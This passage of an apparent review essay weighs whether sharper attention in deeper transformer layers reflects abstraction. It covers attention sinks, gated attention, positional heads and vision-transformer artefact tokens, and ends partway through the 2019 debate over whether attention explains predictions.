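Another of their experiments does hold depth constant. In a chosen layer of the model with 573 million parameters, they gave an extra pass over the data to either the two heads with the highest entropy (the broad heads) or the two with the lowest (the sharp heads). They then compared perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Without an extra pass, it was 23.97. Repeating the broad heads lowered it to 23.45 in layer 2, 23.49 in layer 8 and 23.50 in layer 16, while repeating the sharp heads lowered it to 23.50, 23.51 and 23.80 in the same layers. Repeating the broad heads helped more in all three layers, but only the gap in layer 16 is sizeable, and each figure comes from a single training run. The experiment measures which heads gain from additional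 computation, which isn't quite the same as which heads matter most.

By contrast, *Entropy Meets Importance*, the pruning study mentioned earlier, removed high-entropy heads and reported stable performance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this result but object that the study tested only simple sentiment classification. Together, these findings do not support a general rule connecting a head's sharpness to its importance.

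The repeated heads also gave a small example of attention sharpening without a hierarchy. Chen and colleagues examined one head in layer 2 over three passes on two example texts, weighting its attention by the length of the value vectors. Attention was scattered in the first pass and concentrated in later passes on words relevant to the answer, such as "carbon" in a scientific passage. All three passes used the same weights in the same layer, so repeating the operation on its own results was enough to narrow the attention, without a later layer that had learned something more abstract.

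### Image models

Most of the evidence on vision transformers concerns attention distance, not entropy. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that distance grows with depth, and later work on models trained with labelled images reported a mixture of local and global heads in early layers and only global heads in late layers. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) examined whether this holds for other kinds of training by comparing six vision transformers with the same architecture, 12 layers of 12 heads, on 5,000 photographs. Two learned from labels or captions. Two learned by contrastive training, in which a model must recognise altered views of the same image, and two by reconstruction, in which it fills in hidden or corrupted parts of an image.

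In all six models, average attention distance was fairly high in the first layers and dipped around layers 3 to 6. It then rose again in the models trained with labels, captions or contrastive learning, and their last layers contained only global heads. It stayed lower in the models trained by reconstruction, which kept a mixture of local and global heads in their late layers. The architecture was the same, so training must account for the difference, as it did in the CutMix experiment. Walmer and colleagues plausibly suggest that a model that has to rebuild every part of a picture needs late attention that covers the whole picture.

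The late attention maps also looked different. In the contrastive models, the classification token attended mainly to foreground objects. In the models trained on labels or captions, attention from the middle layers onwards formed sparse, repeating patterns with no apparent relation to the scene. These patterns remained after averaging over 5,000 photographs, so the same positions must attract attention in many of them.

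Yet the features in those layers continued to improve. Walmer and colleagues also measured how closely the attention of the best head in each layer overlapped with labelled objects. The overlap stopped rising by layers 3 to 6 in all six models, and it dropped around the middle of the network in the two with the sparse patterns. If abstraction depended on attention focusing ever more closely on objects, these two models should have stopped improving at that point. Walmer and colleagues suspect that the later layers have finished analysing the scene and are working on the final decision. This would explain the result, but it would also mean that the attention map is least informative in the layers that do the most abstract processing.

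*Shallow to Deep* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar curve in the image encoders of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The study aimed to find patches that the encoder could discard to save computation. Distance was high in the very shallow layers, lower in the middle and high again in the deep ones. The classification token's attention looked chaotic in layer 3, covered the main objects in layer 9 and was concentrated on a few "hub" tokens by layer 15.

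They interpret this as a progression from edges to objects to abstract meaning. Their best evidence is that attention in the shallow layers had a similarity of about 0.8 to the output of a standard edge-detection program, and that this similarity decreased with depth. This shows which patches the token attends to, but not that the layers compute edges, since patches with strong contrast could attract attention for other reasons.

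In their pruning test, Zhang and colleagues raised average performance from 95.4 to 96.1 percent of the full model's by discarding low-attention patches only from the middle layers onwards instead of from the start, when a third of the patches remained at the end. They conclude that attention in shallow layers is an unreliable guide to a patch's importance. But starting later also gave every patch more layers in which to pass on its information, which might be enough to explain such a small gain.

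The interpretation of the deep layers is the weakest part. Zhang and colleagues call them an abstract semantic aggregation phase, but they also compare the hubs to attention sinks, which merely absorb spare attention. Evidence that the hubs collect and redistribute information about the whole image would support their interpretation, but the concentration of attention can't provide it because it looks the same in both cases.

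### When words attend to images

*HiDe* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces attention from the words of a question to the patches of an image inside the language part of two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. It uses V\*Bench, a set of 191 questions about details in high-resolution images. Because the correct regions are known, the study could measure how much attention they received in each layer, which is more informative than entropy alone.

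Attention to the correct regions was strongest in the middle layers and weaker in later ones. Liu and colleagues think that the deeper layers shift from processing visual detail to integrating meaning and reasoning. Walmer and colleagues explain late layers in a similar way, but neither study tests its explanation directly. If Liu and colleagues are right, attention focuses less on the evidence as processing becomes more abstract, which would contradict the claim that late sharpening shows abstraction.

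The result also depends on which words' attention is measured. Attention from nouns and other meaningful words fell on compact areas, while attention from function words such as "the" was scattered. An average over the whole question mixes the two. The raw maps also contained visual sinks, which Liu and colleagues reduced by smoothing each map and subtracting the attention that words in a generic search prompt produced.

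When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL 7B crops of the regions highlighted in the cleaned maps, alongside the original picture, its accuracy rose from 79.1 to 92.1 percent. The maps localise targets less precisely than they appear to. The resulting boxes covered 91 percent of the target area on average, but only about 9 percent of what they enclosed was target. V\*Bench targets can be tiny, so boxes this loose are still a good way to narrow a search.

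Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Pre-Training of Vision Encoders with Large Language Models*, report the opposite trend in a system called HIVE. They connected a small language model to an image encoder at several depths, so that the language model's early layers attend to the encoder's early features and its later layers to later features. In their maps, attention falls on small, specific regions in the lower layers and is scattered in the higher ones. They interpret the focused attention as capturing textures and edges, and the scattered attention as reflecting "abstract and global semantic concepts".

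The evidence is a single figure with attention maps for five words from one prompt ("a", "words", "today", "cross" and "logo"), with no measure of entropy or distance. HIVE improved on the original encoder in question answering, for example from 57.74 to 58.05 percent on the GQA benchmark, but a better score isn't evidence of what scattered attention means. A simpler explanation also needs to be ruled out. By the later layers of an image encoder, each patch's vector has taken in information from many other patches. If those vectors have become more alike, a word's attention scores will differ less between patches, and its attention will spread whether or not the features are abstract.

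### Opposite patterns with the same interpretation

Researchers have now connected almost every possible course with abstraction or refinement.

| Attention with increasing depth | Model | Interpretation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrows | OPT-1.3B | "Progressive refinement" | Dangal and Shakya |
| Gathers on hubs | Image encoders of vision-language models | Abstract semantic aggregation | Zhang and colleagues |
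| Widens | HIVE | Abstract concepts and "progressive refinement" | Lee and colleagues |
| Varies little | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "Controlled abstraction" | Adeseye and colleagues |
| Varies greatly | Qwen3-1.7B | "Dynamic specialization" | Adeseye and colleagues |

Each of these views is reasonable on its own, and no single team holds them all, but the results they interpret can't all be evidence for the same hypothesis. Let *p* be the probability that attention narrows if a model has a learned hierarchy, and *q* the probability that it narrows if the model has none. Narrowing supports the hierarchy only if *p* is greater than *q*. In that case 1 − *p* is smaller than 1 − *q*, so attention that fails to narrow counts against the hierarchy. For example, if *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.5, narrowing multiplies the odds of a hierarchy by 1.6, and any other result multiplies them by 0.4. If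 *p* and *q* are equal, neither result changes the odds.

Adding more possible outcomes doesn't remove the difficulty. Narrowing and widening could both support a hierarchy if models without one tended to keep their attention equally broad throughout. An even profile would then count against a hierarchy, but Adeseye and colleagues describe the most even of their four profiles as controlled abstraction. The probabilities of all outcomes must add up to 1 with or without a hierarchy, so if any outcome is more likely with one, at least one other must be less likely. An interpretation that fits every outcome therefore hasn't passed a test.

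The best defence is that attention should widen with depth in encoders that assemble objects and narrow in models that search a picture for an answer. HIVE doesn't easily fit this explanation, because its words attend to an image just as they do in the models in *Seeing but Not Believing*, but its attention doesn't narrow with depth as theirs does. HIVE's unusual connections could explain the difference, but that idea would need testing on a new model because it would have been proposed after the results were known.

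### The measured profiles

The table numbers layers from 1.

| Source | Model and data | Measure | Course from first to last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* | GPT-2 small, 10,000 Wikipedia sentences | Content entropy of each head | Many broad heads in layers 1–2, mixed afterwards |
| The same study | The same | Attention distance | Shortest in layers 3–5, greatest in the deepest |
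| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-1B, 11 tasks | Normalised entropy of the last token | Falls, rises, falls, rises, falls |
| Adeseye and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2-1B, TruthfulQA | Entropy in nats | Broad in layer 1, sharp in 2–3, broad in 7–10, sharp in 13, 14 and 16 |
| The same study | Gemma-3-1B | The same | Broadest in layer 9, sharpest in layer 18 of 26 |
| The same study | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | The same | Sharpest in layer 1, broadest in layer 8 of 28 |
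| The same study | Qwen3-1.7B | The same | Broadest in layer 2, sharpest in layer 25 of 28 |
| Nishat and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, two grid puzzles | Entropy in nats | Falls in the final layers |
| The same study | Mixture-of-experts model | The same | Falls early and again around layer 20 |
| The same study | Encoder-decoder model | The same, for the decoder's attention to the new grid | Stays broad or falls to about 1, depending on training |
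| Walmer and colleagues | Six vision transformers, 5,000 photographs | Attention distance | Dips in layers 3–6, then rises in four models and stays lower in two |
| Zhang and colleagues | Image encoders of vision-language models | Attention distance | High, lower, high again |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, V\*Bench | Attention to the correct region | Strongest in the middle layers |
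| Lee and colleagues | HIVE, five words from one prompt | Visual inspection | Widens |

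## What besides abstraction can make attention sharpen?

In LLaMA-3.2-1B, attention is sharpest in the third of 16 layers. Several causes other than abstraction can make attention entropy fall that early, and the best documented is the attention sink.

### Why an idle head needs a sink

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it always adds a weighted average of value vectors to the residual stream, even when that average is of no use. For example, a head may attend to earlier occurrences of the current word when there are none. Spreading its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens would still add the average of their value vectors. Putting a share *s* of 0.95 on a token whose value vector is close to zero shrinks that contribution to about a twentieth.

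Such a share takes a large lead in the matching scores. If *n* other tokens all score 0, the sink needs a score of

$$\ln\frac{n\,s}{1-s}$$

which is 9.9 for a share of 0.95 among 1,000 other tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how Llama and Qwen models arrive at this lead. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same fixed linear map to it in every prompt. This turns its vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward block amplifies, and the result is a massive activation. In each of seven models, more than 98 percent of the vocabulary produced one when placed first. In Llama 2 7B the extreme values enter the residual stream in the second of 32 layers, and another feed-forward block cancels them in the 31st.

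Before each attention block, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard length. In the first token's vector, a few extreme entries account for nearly all of the length, so rescaling shrinks the rest to almost nothing. The resulting vector, and therefore the token's key, is nearly the same whatever the word. In some heads, the queries of other tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, so the first token receives more attention in any text.

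If heads attend to the first token because its value vector is near zero, making that vector larger should weaken the sink. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) made such a change in *Value Residual Learning*, though their aim was to carry word-level information into deep layers. They added each token's value vector from the first layer, where the first token's value is not yet near zero, to its value vectors in later layers, and sinks weakened considerably. Su (2026), in *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors*, compared the same design with a standard model at about 450 million parameters. The first token's share of attention, averaged over layers, was 25.8 percent in the standard model and 2.1 percent with the new design. The new design also predicted text better, with a perplexity of 14.32 compared with 14.79.

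### Three phases in depth

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran six language models, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on 7,500 school arithmetic problems. In each layer they recorded the length of the first token's vector and the sink rate, which is the proportion of heads in which the first token receives at least 30 percent of the attention on average. They proposed a three-phase theory called Mix-Compress-Refine.

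| Phase | Depth | Attention | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 0–20% | Spread over many tokens | No massive activation yet |
| Compression | 20–85% | Largely on the first token | Massive activation on the first token |
| Refinement | 85–100% | Sharp, often on a fixed position | Vectors return to similar lengths |

The first boundary is abrupt. The first token's vector grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first six layers, and the sink rate jumps towards 1. Average attention entropy drops from about 0.7 to between 0.3 and 0.4 on the paper's scale. In a given model, the boundary fell in the same layer for every input, such as layer 5 in Pythia 410M. This seems inconsistent with the idea that attention narrows once the model has understood enough of the particular text.

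Attention sinks explain the early drop in other studies' entropy curves better than they explain the rest of those curves. A long middle phase of sinks would keep entropy low, but in LLaMA-3.2-1B entropy climbs back to 2.74 nats in the eighth layer, and Chen and colleagues found a similar rise in three models.

To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B, deleting only what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. The massive activation never formed, and the sink rate, normally between 0.85 and 1.0, was 0 at every depth. In this model, then, that one contribution accounts for the sinks in all later layers. But Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in more than one stage, and in some models sinks survived the edit.

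"Compression" in this theory sounds like abstraction, as if the model were throwing away detail and keeping the gist. The measure behind it doesn't establish that. The researchers stack the vectors of all tokens into a matrix and ask how evenly the total squared length divides among independent directions. This gives an entropy of the vectors, which is a different quantity from attention entropy. They prove that one very long vector must make it collapse. Let *M* be the squared length of the first token's vector and *R* the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The share of the strongest direction, *p*₁, then satisfies

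$$p_1 \ge \frac{M}{M+R}$$

Suppose the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 1,000 others. *M* is then 1,000 times *R*, and one direction accounts for 99.9 percent of the total, even if the other tokens' vectors haven't changed. In the Llama edit, this entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The valley therefore mostly reflects the first token. Similarly, a sink can make attention entropy fall without any head becoming more selective about content.

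The team also trained probes on every layer to answer multiple-choice questions and classify sentences, which gives better evidence about abstraction. Accuracy peaked between 25 and 75 percent of the way through the models, then declined. The middle layers may well hold the most abstract information, as the theory proposes. But if so, probes can read that information best in layers where many heads attend to an uninformative token, and less well in the last layers, where attention is sharp for other reasons.

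### Giving heads an off switch

If sinks exist because heads have no way to be silent, a head with an off switch shouldn't need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained models with such a switch. Their output gate multiplies a head's output *Y* by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model calculates from the current token's vector *x*:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(xW)$$

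Here *W* is a learned matrix, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. They compared many variants of a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, each trained on 400 billion tokens. The activation column below gives the largest value in the residual stream, averaged over layers.

| Version | Attention to the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
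|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Output gate | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Output gate that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |
| Output gate with the same setting for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |

The output gate removed nearly all of the sink. In layer 21, the first token's share of attention fell from 83 to 4 percent. The trained gate's setting averaged only 0.116, so the model kept most head outputs close to off most of the time. In the most informative control (third row), a gate that could only turn a head down by half left the sinks almost untouched, as one would expect if sinks serve to silence the head.

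Scores also rose, from 58.79 to 60.82 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 52.92 to 55.27 on the GSM8K arithmetic test. The disappearance of the sinks can't explain all of the improvement, because the gate that never closes fully achieved almost half of the gain in perplexity with the sinks still present. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the extra non-linear step that any gate adds.

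Two other teams obtained the same result with different models. In Su's comparison, gating cut attention to the first token from 25.8 to 0.9 percent, and perplexity fell slightly, from 14.79 to 14.64. The compression valley also disappeared. In Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, the sinks almost disappeared while perplexity stayed at about 10.

These experiments weaken the usual reading of attention maps more than the layer-by-layer measurements do. Two models with nearly the same design and the same training data predict text about equally well, yet one sends almost half of its attention to the first token and the other sends hardly any. The two have probably learned similar abstractions, though perplexity can't prove it. If they have, the first model's concentrated attention isn't a sign of those abstractions.

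In the last layer of the ungated model, heads already tended to attend to individual tokens within the text, and the gate strengthened this tendency. So sinks are not the only cause of sharp attention late in a model, and the sharpness that remains without them is more likely to be meaningful.

### Editing a model and training a new one

The last row of the table seems to contradict the Llama 3 edit. A gate on the value vectors cut the largest activations to about an eighth, but sinks persisted, and Qiu and colleagues concluded that massive activations are not necessary for them. (They write that this gate doesn't reduce attention to the first token. By their own figures it does, from 46.7 to 29.7 percent, which is a weaker sink but still a sink.)

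Sun and colleagues tested this more thoroughly by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, each with one part of the setup changed. Their sink ratio, like the sink rate above, measures how common sinks are among heads.

| Version | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra rescaling after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Extra rescaling, with input rescaling only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
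| Rescaling replaced by a function that caps each entry separately | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Output gate | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Training only on predictions with a long preceding text | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

The second, third and fourth versions have much smaller activations than the standard model, but about as many sinks or more. The last version has activations ten times as large and far fewer sinks. Large activations and sinks can therefore occur mostly without each other.

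These results are compatible because they come from different kinds of experiment. Editing a trained model leaves all its other weights unchanged. The heads of Llama 3 8B had learned queries that match the key of one enormous vector, so removing that vector leaves the queries with nothing to match. The edit shows what causes sinks in this particular model. When researchers train a new model that can't form massive activations, every weight can adapt, and the model learns another way to single out the first token. This shows that the architecture doesn't require massive activations to produce sinks.

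Both the usual route to a sink and the alternative routes lower attention entropy without involving more abstract content. Because a sink can form by any of these routes, a check for massive activations can't rule one out, and a researcher has to look at the attention itself.

### Heads that follow position

In the late layers of many models, attention shifts away from the first token but stays sharp. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found two common patterns in these layers. In identity heads, each token attends to itself, and in previous-token heads, each token attends to the one before it. They link both patterns to rotary position encoding, a common way to represent token positions.

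Rotary encoding turns pairs of entries in the query and the key through an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair starts out with an angle φ between query and key, and each position adds a turn of θ, then the pair contributes

$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\varphi + (i-j)\,\theta\big)$$

to the score between tokens *i* and *j*. Only the difference between their positions matters. If a head learns queries and keys that are almost the same for every word, with φ = −θ, this contribution is greatest when *j* is the token just before *i*. A single pair gives a broad peak that repeats at regular distances. Many pairs that turn at different speeds can add up to one sharp peak.

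A previous-token head, however sharp, selects a token by its position and not by any property of the text, so it would make the same choice in a poem, a tax form or a list of random words. An identity head is an even clearer case because it collects nothing from any other token. If half of a layer's heads changed from an even spread to one of these patterns, the layer's mean entropy would halve even though no head had detected anything abstract. The researchers point out that average entropy can't distinguish a sink from an identity head or a previous-token head.

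Their evidence for the role of rotary encoding is weak. Among the models they measured, those with rotary encoding ended with sharp attention, and the one without it, Bloom 1.7B, returned to broad mixing. Bloom also differs from the others in other ways, so this one exception can't show that the encoding was responsible. Su's standard model also uses rotary encoding, but its attention entropy rises suddenly at the end, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. A previous-token head doesn't require rotary encoding either, since GPT-2 has one without it. Positional heads are a source of sharp attention in late layers, but it is still unclear how much the encoding contributes.

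### The size of the scores

Attention also sharpens if the matching scores grow, as in the cat sentence when all four scores doubled. The general rule is simple. If we multiply every score *s*ⱼ by a factor β, entropy changes with β at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(s)$$

where Var(*s*) is the variance of the original scores, weighted by the current attention weights. A variance is never negative, so for any positive β, larger scores mean lower entropy unless all the scores are equal. A later layer could thus look more decisive than an earlier one because its query and key matrices contain larger numbers, although both layers would rank the tokens identically.

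Vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer as layers add to them, but they are rescaled to a standard length before each attention block. Their growth alone therefore doesn't raise the attention scores, and any increase has to come from the learned matrices.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who varied the size of the heads. As they increased the number of entries in each query and key from 8 to 128, the sink ratio rose at every step, from 4.1 to 46.0 percent. In their view, a larger head has room to separate the sink's key from all the others and so give it a much higher score. Larger heads also improved perplexity, from 11.3 to 10.1. But the experiment changed the capacity of the heads as well as the gaps between scores, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the scores' scale.

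Training has a similar effect. When the same team doubled the training text to 200 billion tokens, the sink ratio rose from 46.0 to 63.3 percent and perplexity fell from 10.1 to 9.5. Poorly chosen learning rates tended to produce worse models with fewer sinks. Someone comparing a weak model with a strong one may therefore find sharper attention in the strong one and attribute it to better concepts when it reflects more sinks.

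### One training technique and a gradient in depth

The clearest case of a training recipe changing the profile across layers comes from image models. In the CutMix experiment, Santiago Toledo and Martínez first compared a plain recipe with a modern one that combines CutMix, automatic changes to colour and geometry, and slightly softened labels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the most local head had an average attention distance of 0.316 under the plain recipe and 0.008 under the modern one. CutMix alone reduced it to 0.021.

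A distance of 0.008 is far smaller than the gap between neighbouring patches. The model divides each picture into an 8 by 8 grid of patches, and neighbours are 0.101 apart on the paper's scale. Any attention that leaves a patch must travel at least that far, so on average no more than 8 percent of this head's attention can leave. The head is therefore close to an identity head, in which each patch attends only to itself. It shows that the first layer has nearly stopped attending to other patches, which is not quite the same as detecting edges or other local features.

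Attention distance and entropy both increase with depth in this model. The first layer contains a head with a normalised entropy of 0.047, while the later layers come to resemble those of the plain model, where every head is above 0.55. The paper calls this gradient hierarchical, but if sharper attention meant more abstraction, the early layers would be more abstract than the later ones.

The proposed mechanism is plausible, though nobody has tested it directly. In a picture altered by CutMix, distant patches may belong to a different object, so a model that relies on nearby patches will make fewer mistakes. The size of the effect depends heavily on the data. The modern recipe reduced the smallest distance only from 0.317 to 0.199 on CIFAR-10, and only from 0.301 to 0.244 on Tiny-ImageNet.

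Adding CutMix to the plain recipe raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 48.53 to 55.12 percent. Adding the automatic colour and geometry changes instead raised it to 55.22 percent, but the smallest attention distance stayed at 0.254. The second model classified about as well without the strongly local first layer, so the gradient isn't necessary for that level of accuracy.

The amount of training data can have a similar effect. Santiago Toledo and Martínez summarise earlier work by Raghu and colleagues, in which large vision transformers developed local heads in their lower layers when trained on about 300 million images but not when trained on 1.2 million.

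### Artefact tokens in images

Vision transformers also have a version of the sink. Zhou and colleagues note that trained models often attend strongly to background areas with little information, such as a patch of plain sky. These artefact tokens appear as bright, isolated spots on a heat map. *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, by Darcet and colleagues, describes them and proposes adding a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input. The registers can then act as sinks in place of the image patches.

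Darcet and colleagues found that artefact tokens carry information about the whole image, although they have lost much of the detail of their own patch. This distinguishes them from the first token of a language model. A model may be using dull parts of the picture as working memory. Concentrated attention on such a token could then be part of a real stage of processing, but the position of the bright spot on the photograph does not show what the model has detected there.

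The hub tokens that Zhang and colleagues found in deep layers of image models could be artefact tokens, which would give some support to their idea that hubs gather abstract information. The sparse patterns that Walmer and colleagues saw in image models trained on labels or captions are harder to explain as artefact tokens, because they tend to fall at certain positions, whereas artefact tokens form on the dullest patches, whose positions change from one picture to the next.

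### What random weights already produce

In some architectures, attention already differs between layers at random weights. *Multiscale Vision Transformers* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) describes a video model that uses a fine grid in its early layers and coarser grids later. In the base version, the grid for each frame shrinks from 56 by 56 positions to 7 by 7, while the vector at each position grows from 96 to 768 entries. Before any training, Fan, Xiong and colleagues compared the model's attention distance with that of a plain vision transformer initialised the same way. All layers of the plain model had about the same distance, whereas those of the multiscale model differed strikingly, and its range of distances was about four times as large. An observer could mistake these differences for a learned division of labour between local and global layers.

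Training then changed both models, so that distance increased steadily with depth in the plain transformer and rose and fell in the multiscale model. The increase in the plain transformer is therefore a product of training, but in the multiscale model only the difference between the trained and untrained profiles could be.

Language models can have built-in differences between layers too. GPT OSS 20B alternates between layers that can attend to the whole text and layers that can attend only to a window of recent tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that attention to the first token rises and falls from one layer to the next in this model, and they suggest this happens because heads in the windowed layers often can't attend to that token.

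In ordinary language models, sinks do come from training. Zhou and colleagues found no concentration of attention in a 468-million-parameter model with random weights, but clear concentration in trained models. However, their measure can miss sharp attention, because it averages the attention that each token *receives* and takes the entropy of those averages. If every token attended only to itself, all tokens would receive the same amount, and this entropy would be at its maximum even though each token's attention was perfectly sharp.

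The paper also says that a higher value means more clustering, which contradicts the formula it prints. That formula is the standard one, and its value is highest when all tokens receive equal attention. The contradiction affects another of the paper's results, that attention in Llama 8B and Mistral 7B is concentrated, then dispersed, then concentrated again with increasing depth. If the curves follow the printed formula, attention may instead be dispersed, then concentrated, then dispersed again, which would fit Mix-Compress-Refine better.

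Independent evidence supports the comparison with random weights. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues examined checkpoints of the Pythia models saved throughout training. Sinks and massive activations appeared together at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and remained. Even with random weights, the first token has a small advantage because every later token can attend to it. If every token in a 2,048-token text spread its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to, the first would receive about 0.4 percent of the total, which is eight times the average share but still far below 46.7 percent.

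Sharpening caused by sinks is therefore learned. Comparison with an untrained model can rule out the architecture as the cause of a pattern, but training may have added a way for heads to contribute little to the output, rather than abstractions.

### Sinks in a staged computation

None of these causes rules out a hierarchy. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues described involve real composition, but they also depend on a previous-token head and attend to a sink token when there is no match.

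Some evidence even suggests that sinks depend on results from earlier layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues took 20,000 web texts and compared those that produced the strongest sinks with those that produced the weakest. The two groups differed in the middle and last layers, but the early mixing was nearly the same. So some heads are idle for one text and active for another.

In their gating experiments, Sun and colleagues found that the sink ratio remained at 41.1 percent when gates could use only a token's position and at 31.1 percent when they could use only its original word vector. Sinks almost disappeared only when gates used the token's current vector, which contains what earlier layers have added from the context. If the gates do the job that sinks did, whether a head falls silent must depend on that context too. This is modest evidence that later layers use the output of earlier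 ones.

That doesn't mean they use it for anything abstract. The same team found that, when active, heads with sinks attend mostly to nearby tokens. When they trained only on predictions with at least 2,048 tokens of preceding text, the sink ratio fell to 1.2 percent. They conclude that sinks mainly help a head ignore distant text when the next word depends on the last few.

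## Does the model use what it sharply attends to?

Even when a head attends to a meaningful word or part of an image rather than a sink, its attention weights show only where it collects information. The model's answer may depend on something else. Researchers first debated this in models simpler than transformers.

### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the common assumption that heavily weighted words are responsible for a prediction. In most of their models, a recurrent network reads the text word by word in both directions and gives each word a vector that depends on the words around it. A single attention layer then takes a weighted sum of these vectors, and the model uses this sum to predict, for example, whether a film review is positive or whether a hospital patient has diabetes.

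If attention identifies the words responsible for a prediction, it should agree with other measures of each word's influence. Jain and Wallace compared it with gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input, and with the effect of deleting the word. They scored the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, attention scored 0.37 against gradients and about 0.30 against deletion. On posts about hockey and baseball, it scored only 0.08 to 0.13 against gradients. Gradients and deletion usually agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either.

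The result depended on the network beneath the attention layer. With a simple layer that processes each word separately, the score against gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network lowers the score because its vector for one word may contain information about all the others, so a weight on that vector may not show the importance of that word alone.

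In their other experiment, they changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model alone. For one negative review, the model's attention emphasised the word "waste". They found a very different set of weights, emphasising "was", that gave the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Such alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset. Sharp attention was only slightly harder to replace than diffuse attention. The main exception was the hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words probably determined the prediction and moving attention away from them changed it.

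Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients and deletion convincing but rejected the conclusion drawn from the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, whereas a real model has to compute the weights for all texts with the same parameters. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the model outputs a single number, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights lead to the same result. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

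Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. They replaced learned attention with equal attention to every word, retrained the model from different random starting points to see how much attention normally varies, and used the model's attention weights to guide a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. They also trained a complete second model, called an adversary, to match the first model's predictions while attending differently. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1.

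| Dataset | Recurrent model, learned attention | Recurrent model, even attention | Simple model, even weights | Simple model, recurrent model's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

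Learned attention mattered for predicting diabetes but hardly at all for classifying short film reviews. On two other datasets, of news and discussion posts, replacing learned attention with uniform attention lowered the score by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these datasets because attention can't explain a prediction that doesn't need it. In the retrained models, attention on patients without diabetes varied widely between ordinary training runs, so the alternative attention patterns that Jain and Wallace found for these patients are less striking than they seem.

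The adversaries succeeded, although their attention differed less from the original than the weights Jain and Wallace had set by hand. On IMDb, one adversary scored 0.906 with clearly different attention. But in three of the four datasets, the original weights guided the simple model well and an adversary's weights guided it poorly. The original attention had therefore learned something about which words matter in general.

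Jain and Wallace showed that attention in these recurrent models does not reliably rank the words behind a prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that it isn't arbitrary either. Both teams accept that a model can make the same predictions with quite different attention. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to find out which inputs matter when other methods exist for that purpose. This objection is fair, but it concerns input words, and the claim about hierarchy is also about what happens inside the model.

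The recurrent models had one attention layer, close to the output. In a transformer, dozens of layers may lie between an attention weight and the answer, so there are more ways for the weight to differ from the token's actual influence on the answer.

### What a weight multiplies

A head's output for token *i* is a sum over the tokens it attends to:

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

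In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length ‖*a*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ)‖ rather than by the attention weight *a*ᵢⱼ alone. Here *x*ⱼ is the vector of token *j* as it enters the head, and *f*(*x*ⱼ) is its value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix *W*ᴼ.

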